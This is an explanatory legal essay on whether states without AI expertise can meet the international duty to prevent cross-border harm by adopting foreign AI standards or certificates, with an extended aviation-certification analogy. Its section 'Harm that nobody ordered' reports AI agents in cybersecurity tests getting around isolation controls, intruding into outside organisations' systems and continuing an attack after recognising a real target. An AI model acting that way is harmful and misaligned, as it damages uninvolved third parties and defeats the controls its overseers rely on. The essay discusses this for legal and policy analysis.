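# Adopting foreign or international AI standards by reference: can states without AI expertise meet their duty to prevent harm this way?

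## What does the duty to prevent harm ask of a state that has no AI experts?

International law requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory or under its control do not cause serious harm in other states. This prevention duty grew out of disputes about factory smoke, river pollution and naval mines, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers advanced artificial intelligence. If it does, many governments would have difficulty meeting it because they employ nobody who can test an AI model. One possible solution is adoption by reference, in which a state gives legal force to a standard or decision from elsewhere by citing it in its own law. Whether that could be enough depends on what the duty requires.

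In a hypothetical small country, citizens and firms use AI systems built abroad, including agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code on their own. A foreign company owns a data centre there and rents computing power to customers the government cannot identify. Some of those customers may run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them. The ministry in charge has a handful of officials, none of whom has ever evaluated a model. If an agent running in that data centre breaks into a hospital network in a neighbouring country, that country's government will want to know what the host state had done to prevent it.

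A country in this position is a low-capacity state, meaning it lacks the staff, money or equipment to evaluate advanced AI systems itself. The term refers only to AI evaluation, so a rich country with excellent courts and tax inspectors can also be a low-capacity state, though it will find it harder to justify remaining one.

### A duty about conduct

The duty to prevent harm is a rule of customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, gives the example of the United States, which stays bound by customary duties on climate change even after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

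The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, described the duty in detail in its opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but they carry great weight as statements of existing law. The Court traced the duty to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, about fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, and to its own Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships.

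The duty is one of due diligence, so a state is judged by what it did rather than by whether harm occurred. It must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to guarantee success. The obligation begins when there is a risk of significant harm, before any damage, and it continues after the state has adopted rules. The Court also requires vigilance in enforcing those rules, so a state that passes a good AI statute and then ignores it falls short. New scientific knowledge can raise the standard, and the state must do more when the possible harm is more probable or more serious. Hosting agents that can break into computer networks therefore calls for a good deal more than hosting a shop's customer-service chatbot, which calls for very little.

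The duty applies to governments even though private companies run most AI systems. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a legal commentary on the opinion, explains that a state answers for its own failure to regulate, so an injured state need not show that the company was acting on the government's behalf. The duty covers activities within the state's jurisdiction or control, even if the data centre is foreign-owned.

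### The Court's seven factors

In paragraphs 280 to 300 of the opinion, the Court set out seven elements that help determine what due diligence requires in a given situation. The Court was writing about greenhouse gases, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation to AI.

| Factor | What the Court expects of states | What it could mean for a state that hosts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | Laws, procedures and enforcement that cover public and private operators, with enough vigilance to make them work | A law on high-risk AI activities, an office that applies it, and the power to stop an operator |
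| Scientific and technological information | Actively seeking the information needed to judge how likely and how serious the harm is; pursuing technical co-operation | Officials who follow published evaluations and incident reports and ask other governments for help |
| Relevant international rules and standards | Taking account of current standards, from binding and non-binding norms alike | Checking national rules against international AI standards |
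| Different capabilities | Doing what the state's own means allow | Lighter demands on a low-capacity state, rising as it gains means |
| Precautionary approach | Not using scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off prevention | Acting although experts disagree about the size of the risk |
| Risk assessment | Assessing planned activities that may do significant harm across borders | An assessment before a large data centre opens or changes its use |
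| Notification and consultation | Warning and consulting other states in good faith where planned activities create a risk | A contact point for neighbours, and early warning of dangerous deployments |

Much of this is ordinary administration. A government can pass a law, keep a register of large data centres, demand incident reports and contact neighbouring states without employing any machine-learning engineers. The difficulty is mainly in two rows, scientific information and risk assessment, which require someone who knows what a model can do.

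The third row makes borrowing standards attractive. The Court said that the relevant standards may come from non-binding norms, including "recommended technical norms and practices". A technical standard can therefore affect what due diligence requires even if it is not a treaty and the state did not help to write it. But standards are only one of the seven factors the Court named, and citing a good standard in national law does not provide the enforcement required under the first factor.

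### What the Court says of less capable states

Two passages bear directly on low-capacity states, and they pull in different directions.

Under paragraph 283, the more lenient paragraph, a state's failure to take preventive measures "may not constitute a lack of due diligence" if the state cannot obtain relevant scientific information and act properly on it, including because it lacks resources. Read alone, this comes close to excusing a ministry with only a handful of officials.

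Paragraphs 290 to 292 are stricter. The Court accepted that capability is a key factor. It quoted the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, as saying that the care expected of a state with a developed economy and highly evolved institutions differs from the care expected of others. But even a poorly placed state must use all the means at its disposal, in line with its capabilities and resources. Those means depend on national circumstances, not only on whether the country is classed as developed or developing. More is required of a state as its capacity grows, and limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption" from due diligence.

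The passages are consistent if paragraph 283 excuses particular failures but never the whole duty. A state that could not have known about a danger, or could do nothing useful about it, may escape blame for that danger. It must still do what it can, and the United Nations court treated seeking information and technical co-operation from others as part of ordinary diligence. Each evaluation that a developer or a better-equipped government publishes makes it harder for a state to claim that it had no access to the science. The state would then have to rely on the second half of the Court's phrase and argue that it could not act properly on what it read. Whether accepting a foreign certificate counts as acting properly is a separate question.

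### Does the duty reach AI at all?

All of this assumes that the duty extends to AI, which is contested. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) writes that the core legal questions about responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm are still poorly worked out.

Those who think that states already have obligations argue for them in two main ways. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, start from the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They concede that scientists do not agree on the probability, but take it to be above zero. They then invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against grave and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law that applies well beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life in human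 rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, they argue, the two create a positive obligation to regulate AI.

The weak step in the argument is the one from precaution to obligation. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle remains in dispute, and in 2025 the ICJ gave it a more modest role, as a guide to how much care an existing duty requires. The argument is also about preventing extinction, so it is less relevant to harms like the hacked hospital.

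The other route starts from general duties. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, wrote about hostile operations over computer networks, but their reasoning would extend easily to AI agents. They argue that international law applies to a new technology by default unless states agree on an exception, and they find a "patchwork" of duties that already apply online. These include the Corfu Channel rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others, the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to persons, property or the environment, and the duty to protect human rights. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, addresses AI directly in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, writing that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their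 territory.

Kenny (2023), of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, rejects this reasoning, again writing about cyber operations. Kenny argues that due diligence describes how well a state must perform some other obligation, which lawyers call a primary rule, so it requires nothing where no primary rule exists. Environmental law has such rules because states spent years developing them, and they cannot simply be transferred to another field. Kenny reads even Corfu Channel narrowly, as a case about the right of ships to pass through coastal waters. The ICJ itself warned in its 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention that it was not laying down a general rule for every duty to prevent.

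Kenny notes that in 2021 a group of government experts, including some from all five permanent members of the Security Council, adopted by consensus a UN report that treats due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary, non-binding norm. In a parallel UN process open to all states, participants could not agree on any such language for the main text of their report. Kenny also knows of no case in which a state defended networks on its territory because it thought a legal duty of due diligence required it to. Coco and de Souza Dias themselves list Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as sceptical of a binding rule.

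Both camps, including Coco and de Souza Dias, treat due diligence as a standard that attaches to other obligations, and Verfassungsblog interprets the 2025 opinion the same way. The camps disagree about whether any primary rule outside the environmental field is broad enough to cover harm that travels through computer networks. The 2025 opinion partly supports each side. The Court extended the prevention duty to the diffuse, cumulative harm of climate change, rejecting some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The rule can therefore be extended to new kinds of damage. But the Court spoke throughout of harm to the environment, and an AI agent that steals credentials does not obviously cause such harm.

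As of late 2026, a general duty to prevent harm from AI is better read as a credible argument than as settled law. Kenny's evidence about state positions on cyber operations is hard to rebut, and nobody has shown that states consider themselves more bound on AI. A cautious government would still plan as though the duty applies, since that means spending some money on a register and a few officials, while a government that did nothing would have to account for years of inaction if the duty proved binding.

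### Harm that nobody ordered

Loss-of-control behaviour, in which an AI system copies itself, improves itself without permission, deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, is the AI risk that fits older categories least well. A polluting factory has a manager who chose to run it that way, whereas an AI system may take a harmful step that no person chose. The Partnership on AI therefore saw a legal gap, since state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and AI agents can act unpredictably.

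Disclosures in July 2026 narrowed that gap. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests, got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

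Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access and were in a simulation. One model carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic later raised the count to four incidents after a further review, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

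OpenAI's case comes closer to the definition of loss-of-control behaviour than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models defeated the controls placed on them. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in the three incidents it first disclosed, and it considers those incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This distinction matters less for the duty to prevent harm than it does for engineers, because in both companies' tests AI agents broke into the computers of outsiders whom no human had chosen as targets. The ICJ, adopting the words of the law of the sea tribunal, said that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". After July 2026, a government would struggle to argue that there were no such indications for AI.

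A state can foresee the risk more easily than it can detect an intrusion. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them in its own records, which no small ministry could have searched. Testing models itself is not a safe substitute for a state either. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing advanced models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. When a customer runs an open-source model in a rented data centre, there may be no developer keeping such records.

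## How does a state adopt another body's standard or decision?

A government that cannot examine an AI model can still give legal effect to the work of people who can. It can adopt the text of a rule, such as a technical standard on how developers must test an agent before release. It can accept a test result, which is a finding about one model on one occasion, or a certificate, which is a decision that a product or a company's way of working meets a stated standard. Most broadly, it can adopt a judgement about another country's whole system of supervision and then accept whatever that system approves.

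As a state adopts more of another body's system, it has less work to do but is also less likely to notice a mistake. A state that adopts only the text of a standard still needs someone to check whether companies follow it, whereas a state that has declared a foreign system equivalent to its own may never see a test report.

### Citing a text

Electropedia's *reference to standards* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as citing standards in a regulation in place of detailed provisions. An exclusive reference makes the standard the only way to comply with the regulation, while an indicative reference makes it one way among others. A dated, or static, reference points to one edition of the standard. If the reference is undated, or dynamic, later revisions apply without any change to the regulation, according to Electropedia's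 *undated reference* (2013).

Suppose that an imaginary country wants to cite an equally imaginary Standard 900 on testing AI agents. Its 2026 edition requires an outside laboratory to test each agent on machines with no internet connection. A static clause could read:

> No person may offer an AI agent to the public unless the agent has passed the tests in Standard 900, 2026 edition.

The dynamic version changes only the ending:

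> No person may offer an AI agent to the public unless the agent has passed the tests in Standard 900, as its publisher amends or replaces it from time to time.

In 2028 the publisher, under pressure from developers who find outside laboratories slow, issues a new edition that lets developers test their own agents. Outside testing remains compulsory under the static clause, but under the dynamic clause the requirement ends on the day of publication, without a vote in parliament and possibly without the ministry noticing.

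The static clause gives less protection than it seems to. Laboratories will probably move to the new edition, and after a few years none may offer the 2026 tests. The ministry would then have to update the law, ignore breaches of it or keep every new agent off the market. A static clause also misses improvements. If the 2028 edition had added a test for agents that hide their abilities, operators in this country could have ignored it. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that European standards take six years on average to develop, and that the European Commission hopes to cut this to four. An edition of an AI standard may therefore describe models that nobody uses any more by the time a parliament cites it.

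Legislators can add a check to either clause. They can let each new edition take effect after, say, 180 days unless the minister objects, or keep the old edition in force until the minister approves the new one. If the ministry does nothing, a weaker edition can take effect under the first design, and the law goes out of date under the second. A ministry with a handful of officials will often do nothing, so the default matters more than the minister's power to depart from it. A third design would apply the new edition at once but keep any safeguard it dropped until the minister decides otherwise. This design best suits a duty to prevent harm, but someone has to compare the two editions, and old and new requirements may conflict.

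### Accepting a decision

Under unilateral recognition, a state accepts the certificates of a named foreign authority and asks for nothing in return. For example, Great Britain continued to accept the EU's CE marking for many goods after it left the EU's single market. This approach is quick because it needs no negotiation, but the foreign authority has promised the state nothing. It may not know that the state relies on its certificates, so it may not warn the state when it withdraws one.

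Mutual recognition agreements can include such promises. In a traditional agreement, designated bodies in each country test products against the other country's rules, and the importing government accepts the results. Australia and New Zealand go further by generally allowing goods that can lawfully be sold in one country to be sold in the other, even where the rules differ. A low-capacity state will struggle to obtain such agreements because it has no AI testing to offer in exchange.

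An equivalence decision covers a whole foreign system. The European Commission, for example, decides which countries protect personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there without further permission. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such decisions about the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Judging a foreign system takes expertise too, so a state without AI experts would probably copy another government's list of trusted countries.

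Under deemed compliance, a state sets a requirement in its own law and treats something else, usually conformity with a standard, as meeting it. The EU's AI Act presumes that high-risk systems meet its requirements if they conform to harmonised standards covering those requirements. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and authorities can rebut the presumption with evidence. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, recommends that governments cite market-driven standards in their rules or treat conformity with them as sufficient. If "sufficient" means conclusive, the regulator could not act against a certified system even after it had done harm. A low-capacity state should avoid that version, because the power to stop an operator is one of the few safeguards it can maintain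 without engineers.

Under reliance, the most limited of these techniques, the national authority uses another authority's assessment as evidence but makes its own decision and is responsible for it. The national authority needs at least one official who can read a test report and ask whether the version tested is the version on sale.

| Technique | Who decides | Who can withdraw | Who answers for an error |
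|---|---|---|---|
| Static reference | The standards body writes the text; the adopting state picks the edition | The adopting state | The adopting state, for choosing and keeping that edition |
| Dynamic reference | The standards body, for every later edition | The adopting state can end the reference; the publisher can change the text | The adopting state, even for an edition it has never read |
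| Unilateral recognition | The foreign authority, product by product | The foreign authority can cancel a certificate; the adopting state can stop accepting them | The adopting state towards its own public; the foreign authority only under its own law |
| Mutual recognition agreement | Bodies that each government designates | Either government, on the agreed terms | Each government towards its partner, for the bodies it designated |
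| Equivalence decision | The adopting state judges the system; the foreign authority judges each product | The adopting state or its courts | The adopting state, for its judgement of the system |
| Deemed compliance | The legislature says what counts; the operator or a certifier shows conformity | The legislature; the regulator in a single case, if the presumption is rebuttable | The operator; also the legislature, if it made the presumption conclusive |
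| Reliance | The national authority | The national authority | The national authority |

The adopting state appears in almost every row of the last column because it always chose what to accept, but it may still be unable to correct what it adopted. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) describes a dispute over an EU directive that limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and relies on International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for the measurement method. A Dutch court found the method inconsistent with the directive because the method took too little account of how smokers partly block the filter. But the Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 that a campaign group with access to the standards could not insist on another method. An AI test could likewise remain legally valid even if it misses how people actually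 use a model.

### Who stands behind a certificate

Certificates depend on a chain of organisations. A standards body publishes the requirements, and a certifier, usually a private company that the applicant pays, checks whether the applicant meets them. This check is called conformity assessment. An accreditation body, often one per country, confirms that the certifier is competent to do it. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an international arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own.

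Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) each ran a global arrangement. According to IAF (2026), Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has since replaced both organisations, and its arrangement covers the same activities. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

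IAAC, the regional group of accreditation bodies in the Americas, explains that an accreditation body is recognised only for the particular activities in which it has shown competence, and advises readers to look up each member's scope. A signatory recognised for food laboratories has not shown that it can judge AI certifiers. An official with no knowledge of machine learning can check whether the certifier is accredited for the standard in question, and whether its accreditation body has signed the arrangement for that kind of work.

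A signatory vouches for the competence of the bodies it accredits, but not for the standard, which may be too weak, or for a certifier's conclusion about a given product. Governments are not parties to the arrangement, so a ministry can accept certificates only through national law.

A company can hold a quality certificate while selling a substandard product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier approved its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law did not generally require the certifier to examine the implants or make surprise visits, although the certifier did have to act on evidence of a problem. The certifier had mainly reviewed the company's procedures and records. ISO/IEC 42001, which ICC calls the cornerstone of AI standards, likewise concerns how an organisation manages its work.

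The chain still costs a poor country far less than a national laboratory would. The World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket*, part of the World Development Report 2025, advises low- and middle-income countries to share costly laboratories with regional partners. It adds that governments often save money by overseeing compliance instead of doing every check in their own facilities. But it warns that requiring all domestic producers to meet international standards, as a shortcut to better quality, can overstretch a government's capacity to enforce them.

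### What trade law encourages

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) requires governments that regulate products to base their rules on relevant international standards where these exist or are about to appear. Under Article 2.5, if a rule follows those standards and serves an aim such as safety, trade judges will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complaining country proves otherwise.

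Article 2.7 is weaker, requiring governments to give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations achieve the aims of their own. Article 6 requires governments to accept foreign test results and certificates whenever possible, even if the procedures differ, but only if they are satisfied that the assurance is as good as their own. They may first consult the exporting country about whether its assessors are competent, and they must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. The article also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

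Each provision allows exceptions for safety. A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and Article 2.2 lists national security and human health or safety as legitimate aims. When Peru challenged EU rules on labelling sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2002 that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate. Article 12.4 adds that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. A state can therefore reject a weak AI standard, but it will need someone who can explain why the standard is weak.

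The agreement has limited force for AI because it covers goods, and much AI reaches customers as a service over the internet. It applies most clearly to AI inside a car or a medical device. The WTO's separate agreement on services allows states to recognise other countries' certificates but doesn't require them to. A state that recognises one country's certificates must give other countries an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve the same. Some influential texts also don't count as international standards. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused that status to a text from a body that countries could join only by invitation. A European harmonised standard would face a similar difficulty, because governments outside Europe have no equal right to help write it.

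### Lawmaking by outsiders

Constitutional lawyers object that a parliament that cites somebody else's text hands part of its power to people voters cannot remove. This objection applies mainly to dynamic references, which bind citizens to text that has not been written yet. With a static reference, legislators can read the edition before they vote. Australian law generally bars ministers and agencies from using dynamic references to outside documents in rules they make under an Act, unless the Act allows it.

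Defenders reply that parliament keeps the power to repeal the reference and that standards bodies only fill in technical detail. ICC similarly argues that references can explain how to meet a regulation but cannot extend it, and that standards do not replace governments. This argument works well for the diameter of a pipe but badly for AI, where a clause on how often an agent may fail a safety test determines how much danger the public must accept. ICC concedes that standards often arise from the needs of those who develop and deploy the technology rather than from regulatory needs.

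The drafting of Europe's AI standards has already drawn a complaint of this kind. The complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee, that its minutes are not public and that the Commission had not made the standards bodies disclose the committee's members. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case entry for the reply of the European Commission (2026), but *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records a request for more openness. If the process is hard to follow from Brussels, a small ministry elsewhere is unlikely to know why a clause changed.

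The World Bank says poorer countries should take part in writing international standards, joining meetings online if necessary. One official following a single committee would not give a small state much influence, but would be able to warn it before a weaker edition of a standard took effect.

### Paying to read the law

Many standards bodies sell their texts, so a law that cites them can bind people to rules they must pay to read. Two non-profit organisations challenged this in the EU after the Commission refused them copies of harmonised standards, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for them in the Public.Resource.Org case. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law once legislation incorporates them, so people must have free access to them.

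The cigarette ruling of 2026 extended this to ISO standards cited in a directive. Access must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and the EU must pay for it. EUbusiness reports that the Commission has since proposed legislating for free access through dedicated online repositories, but Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed.

Standards bodies reply that they own the texts. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2026), welcomed the cigarette ruling because, as they read it, the Court left copyright protection untouched. ISO and the IEC had already sued the Commission in December 2024 over the release of their documents. They argue, among other things, that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards as opposed to harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*,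 2025). The 2026 ruling weakens that distinction, at least where EU legislation imposes the international standard.

None of this binds a state outside the EU, but its citizens have the same reason to read their own law. The state can buy public reading rights or cite only texts that are already free. In Canada, a court cannot convict anyone for breaching a document cited in federal regulations unless the document was accessible at the time of the alleged breach. A low-capacity state could copy that rule at almost no cost, but would then have to arrange access with the publisher before it could punish anyone for a breach.

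## How do states rely on foreign airworthiness certificates?

Most governments that supervise an airline could not certify an airliner's design. A few authorities, chiefly in the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil and China, examine the designs of large passenger aircraft, and other states rely on their work. States have done this under a treaty since the 1940s, so there is a long record of what a small state can rely on others for and how the arrangement fails.

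### One airliner, from design to service

Suppose an airline in Brunei, a country of about 450,000 people, orders a new airliner from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's approval of a design rather than of an individual aircraft. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agrees with the manufacturer on which safety rules apply and then reviews calculations, ground tests and flight tests, usually over several years. As the state of design, the United States remains responsible for the design for as long as aircraft of that type fly.

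Brunei repeats almost none of the foreign review of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *Brunei Darussalam* (2014), a list of Brunei's conditions for importing American aircraft, records that the country issues no type certificates. For an airliner type new to the country, the Department of Civil Aviation makes only a "limited type acceptance evaluation", though it can still demand design changes or refuse an aircraft of unusual or novel design. Larger authorities often validate a foreign type certificate instead, meaning their own engineers re-examine selected parts of the design before approving it.

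The airline's aircraft then needs a certificate of airworthiness. The *Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (2026) from CASA PNG, Papua New Guinea's aviation authority, defines an airworthy aircraft as one that conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The type certificate sets out the approved design, and the certificate of airworthiness confirms that a particular aircraft matches it and is in good order. Brunei issues the certificate of airworthiness because the aircraft is on its register, which makes Brunei the state of registry.

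Brunei too relies on an American export certificate, which must be no more than sixty days old. But it also requires a list of known defects, a record of how the manufacturer built the aircraft, and proof of compliance with every applicable airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft). Only Brunei's own department can waive a directive. The department normally expects a test flight as well, and it inspects any used aircraft before considering a certificate. The FAA's list shows a good deal of checking of individual aircraft. CleanTechnica's *Trust in Transition*, an opinion piece by the consultant Michael Barnard, describes smaller nations as having long accepted American and European approvals automatically, which is roughly true only of the design.

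Once the aircraft enters service, several states share the work of keeping it safe.

| State | What it is responsible for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State of design | The type certificate, and directives when the design proves unsafe | United States |
| State of registry | Each aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and making sure that directives are carried out | Brunei |
| State of the operator | The airline's crews, maintenance and flights | Brunei, or another state if a foreign airline leases the aircraft |
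| State where the aircraft flies or lands | Its own rules of the air, and inspection of the aircraft's documents | Every country on the route |

### The Chicago Convention's bargain

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, provides the legal basis for this division. Under Article 31, an aircraft may fly internationally only with a certificate of airworthiness that its state of registry has "issued or rendered valid". The words "rendered valid" allow the state of registry to endorse a certificate issued elsewhere, but it must make that decision itself.

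Article 33 then obliges other states to recognise the certificate, so an airliner from Brunei can land in Manila without a Philippine engineer examining it. This obligation applies only if the requirements behind the certificate are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. Audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, help other states judge whether the certifying state meets those standards.

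ICAO sets the minimum standards under Article 37, which commits states to seek "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules. Article 33 refers to these standards as they may be established "from time to time", so it works as a dynamic reference. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately, or within sixty days if the standard has been amended. ICAO's Council then informs every other state of the difference.

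Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention, an aircraft that did not meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a full list of its shortcomings with its certificate, and it may enter another state only with that state's permission. Governments can therefore set weaker rules, but they cannot expect other states to recognize the resulting certificates automatically.

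Article 33 does not cover whether a state must register aircraft of a foreign design. Brunei may refuse to register an American aircraft type, but it must normally admit an aircraft of that type that arrives from Singapore with a valid Singaporean certificate. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the FAA grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign-registered ones from US airspace. European authorities soon cleared their own DC-10s to fly, but the American ban continued for several more weeks. In 1981 a US federal appeals court held, in a case brought by British Caledonian Airways, that the ban had breached Article 33. The FAA could refuse the foreign certificates if the requirements behind them were below the international minimum, but not merely because it disagreed with another authority's judgement about the aircraft.

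### When a state can hand over its duties

Leasing companies own many of the world's airliners, and an aircraft may be registered in a country it rarely visits. Article 83 bis addresses this problem by allowing the state of registry to transfer duties to the state where the airline has its main place of business. These duties concern the rules of the air, radio licences, crew licences and certificates of airworthiness. States approved the article in 1980 as an addition to the Convention, and it took effect in 1997. Vaugeois (2026), a legal officer at ICAO, counts 182 parties to it in *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*.

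Unlike ordinary borrowing, the transfer means that the state of registry "shall be relieved of responsibility" for the duties it has transferred, which is why Vaugeois calls the arrangement "transfer not delegation". Another government must agree to take on the duties, and the transfer binds third states only once the parties have registered and published the agreement or informed those states directly. According to Vaugeois, the state of registry's preparations include assessing the other state, and its remaining duties include continuing to monitor that state's oversight.

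Aviation law lets a state transfer responsibility along with the work, but only to a named government that has publicly accepted it. The FAA has not accepted responsibility for Brunei's aircraft, so Brunei remains responsible for them when it accepts an American type certificate. Likewise, when a state simply cites a foreign rule, no other government has agreed to take over its responsibility.

Governments have also been careless with the procedure. An older ICAO legal paper reported that 68% of the parties had not adapted their laws and procedures to such transfers. Most of the agreements that ICAO's auditors reviewed transferred none of the duties listed in Article 83 bis and dealt instead with surveillance that the operator's state already had to carry out.

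As the state of registry, Bermuda still had duties to oversee the airworthiness of aircraft that airlines in Russia were flying under an Article 83 bis arrangement. BCAA's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022), a notice from Bermuda's aviation authority, puts the fleet at more than 700 commercial aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions barred Boeing, Airbus and other manufacturers from supplying Russian airlines with safety data, cut off spare parts and prevented Bermuda's inspectors from doing their work. The authority also knew that some aircraft were still flying after their leases had ended.

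On 12 March 2022 Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of every aircraft under the arrangement, effective on landing for any in the air. The BCAA acted because it could no longer be satisfied that the fleet met its requirements. It did not allege a defect in any particular aircraft.

*Bermuda suspends certification of Russian aircraft as island falls in line* (Palazzo, 2022) reported that the suspension exposed foreign leasing firms to a fall in the value of hundreds of jetliners. The suspension also had limited practical effect, because Bermuda could not stop the aircraft from taking off in Russia, which moved many of them to its own register and kept them flying.

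### Borrowing the rulebook

Some Pacific states adopt another country's aviation rules. Solomon Islands adopted 40 parts of New Zealand's civil aviation rules through the *Civil Aviation (Rules Adoption) Order 2009*, published in the Solomon Islands Gazette. Much of the order consists of substitutions, beginning with "Solomon Islands" for "New Zealand". The adopted parts, including those on aircraft certification and airworthiness directives, incorporate New Zealand's later amendments "unless otherwise stated", so this is a dynamic reference.

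Even so, someone had to read New Zealand's rules closely to adapt them for Solomon Islands. Solomon Islands removed an exemption for certain Boeing 737-200s that were already on New Zealand's register in January 2006, and left out New Zealand's scheme for authorising makers of aircraft parts. It also replaced New Zealand's departures from ICAO standards with its own, since each state has to notify ICAO of where it departs from them.

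In Niue, an island state with fewer than 2,000 people, section 40 of the *Civil Aviation Reform Act 2026* allows the Cabinet to ask for New Zealand's rules to apply. New Zealand's later amendments, including any that relax a rule, then also apply unless the Cabinet blocks them. The Cabinet can drop any provision at any time.

Section 50 of the Act allows Niue's minister to adopt a rule from any ICAO member state, with or without changes. The rule stays in force in Niue even if the other state repeals it, and the minister can direct whether foreign amendments apply. The public must have ready access to the text in Niue. The Act provides for "voluntary alignment" with the standards of the Chicago Convention, to the extent that Niue's Cabinet finds them feasible. The Act's wording implies that Niue is not a party to the Convention.

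Papua New Guinea drafts more of its rules itself. In August 2026 its aviation authority, CASA PNG, proposed new definitions taken from ICAO's annexes, which contain the international standards, and invited public comment. One definition refers to airworthiness codes "established, adopted or accepted" by a state, so borrowing a detailed technical code is an ordinary option even for a country that writes its own rules.

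Good rules have not been enough to produce good supervision. ICAO (2026) reported that Papua New Guinea and Fiji had made significant progress, but that most other small Pacific island states remained below global averages in implementing its requirements. It blamed shortages of money, staff and specialists. For these states, ICAO considers a complete national oversight capability "unlikely to be sustainable". Papua New Guinea and Fiji are much larger than most of their neighbours, so their better results do not show that writing one's own rules works better than copying another state's.

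As a remedy, ICAO proposes pooling expertise in the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), a regional body with ten member states. The plan costs about $13 million up to 2030, around half of it for a training centre. But PASO is short of money and people, much as its members are, and the plan depends on an amended treaty that does not yet have enough ratifications to enter into force. Sharing experts can spread their cost over ten countries, but they still have to be paid every year, and PASO depends on donors. In March 2025, PASO (2025) announced that New Zealand had reaffirmed its support until June 2026, with possible extensions, and that Australia was finalising a new grant.

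### Brunei chooses another certifier

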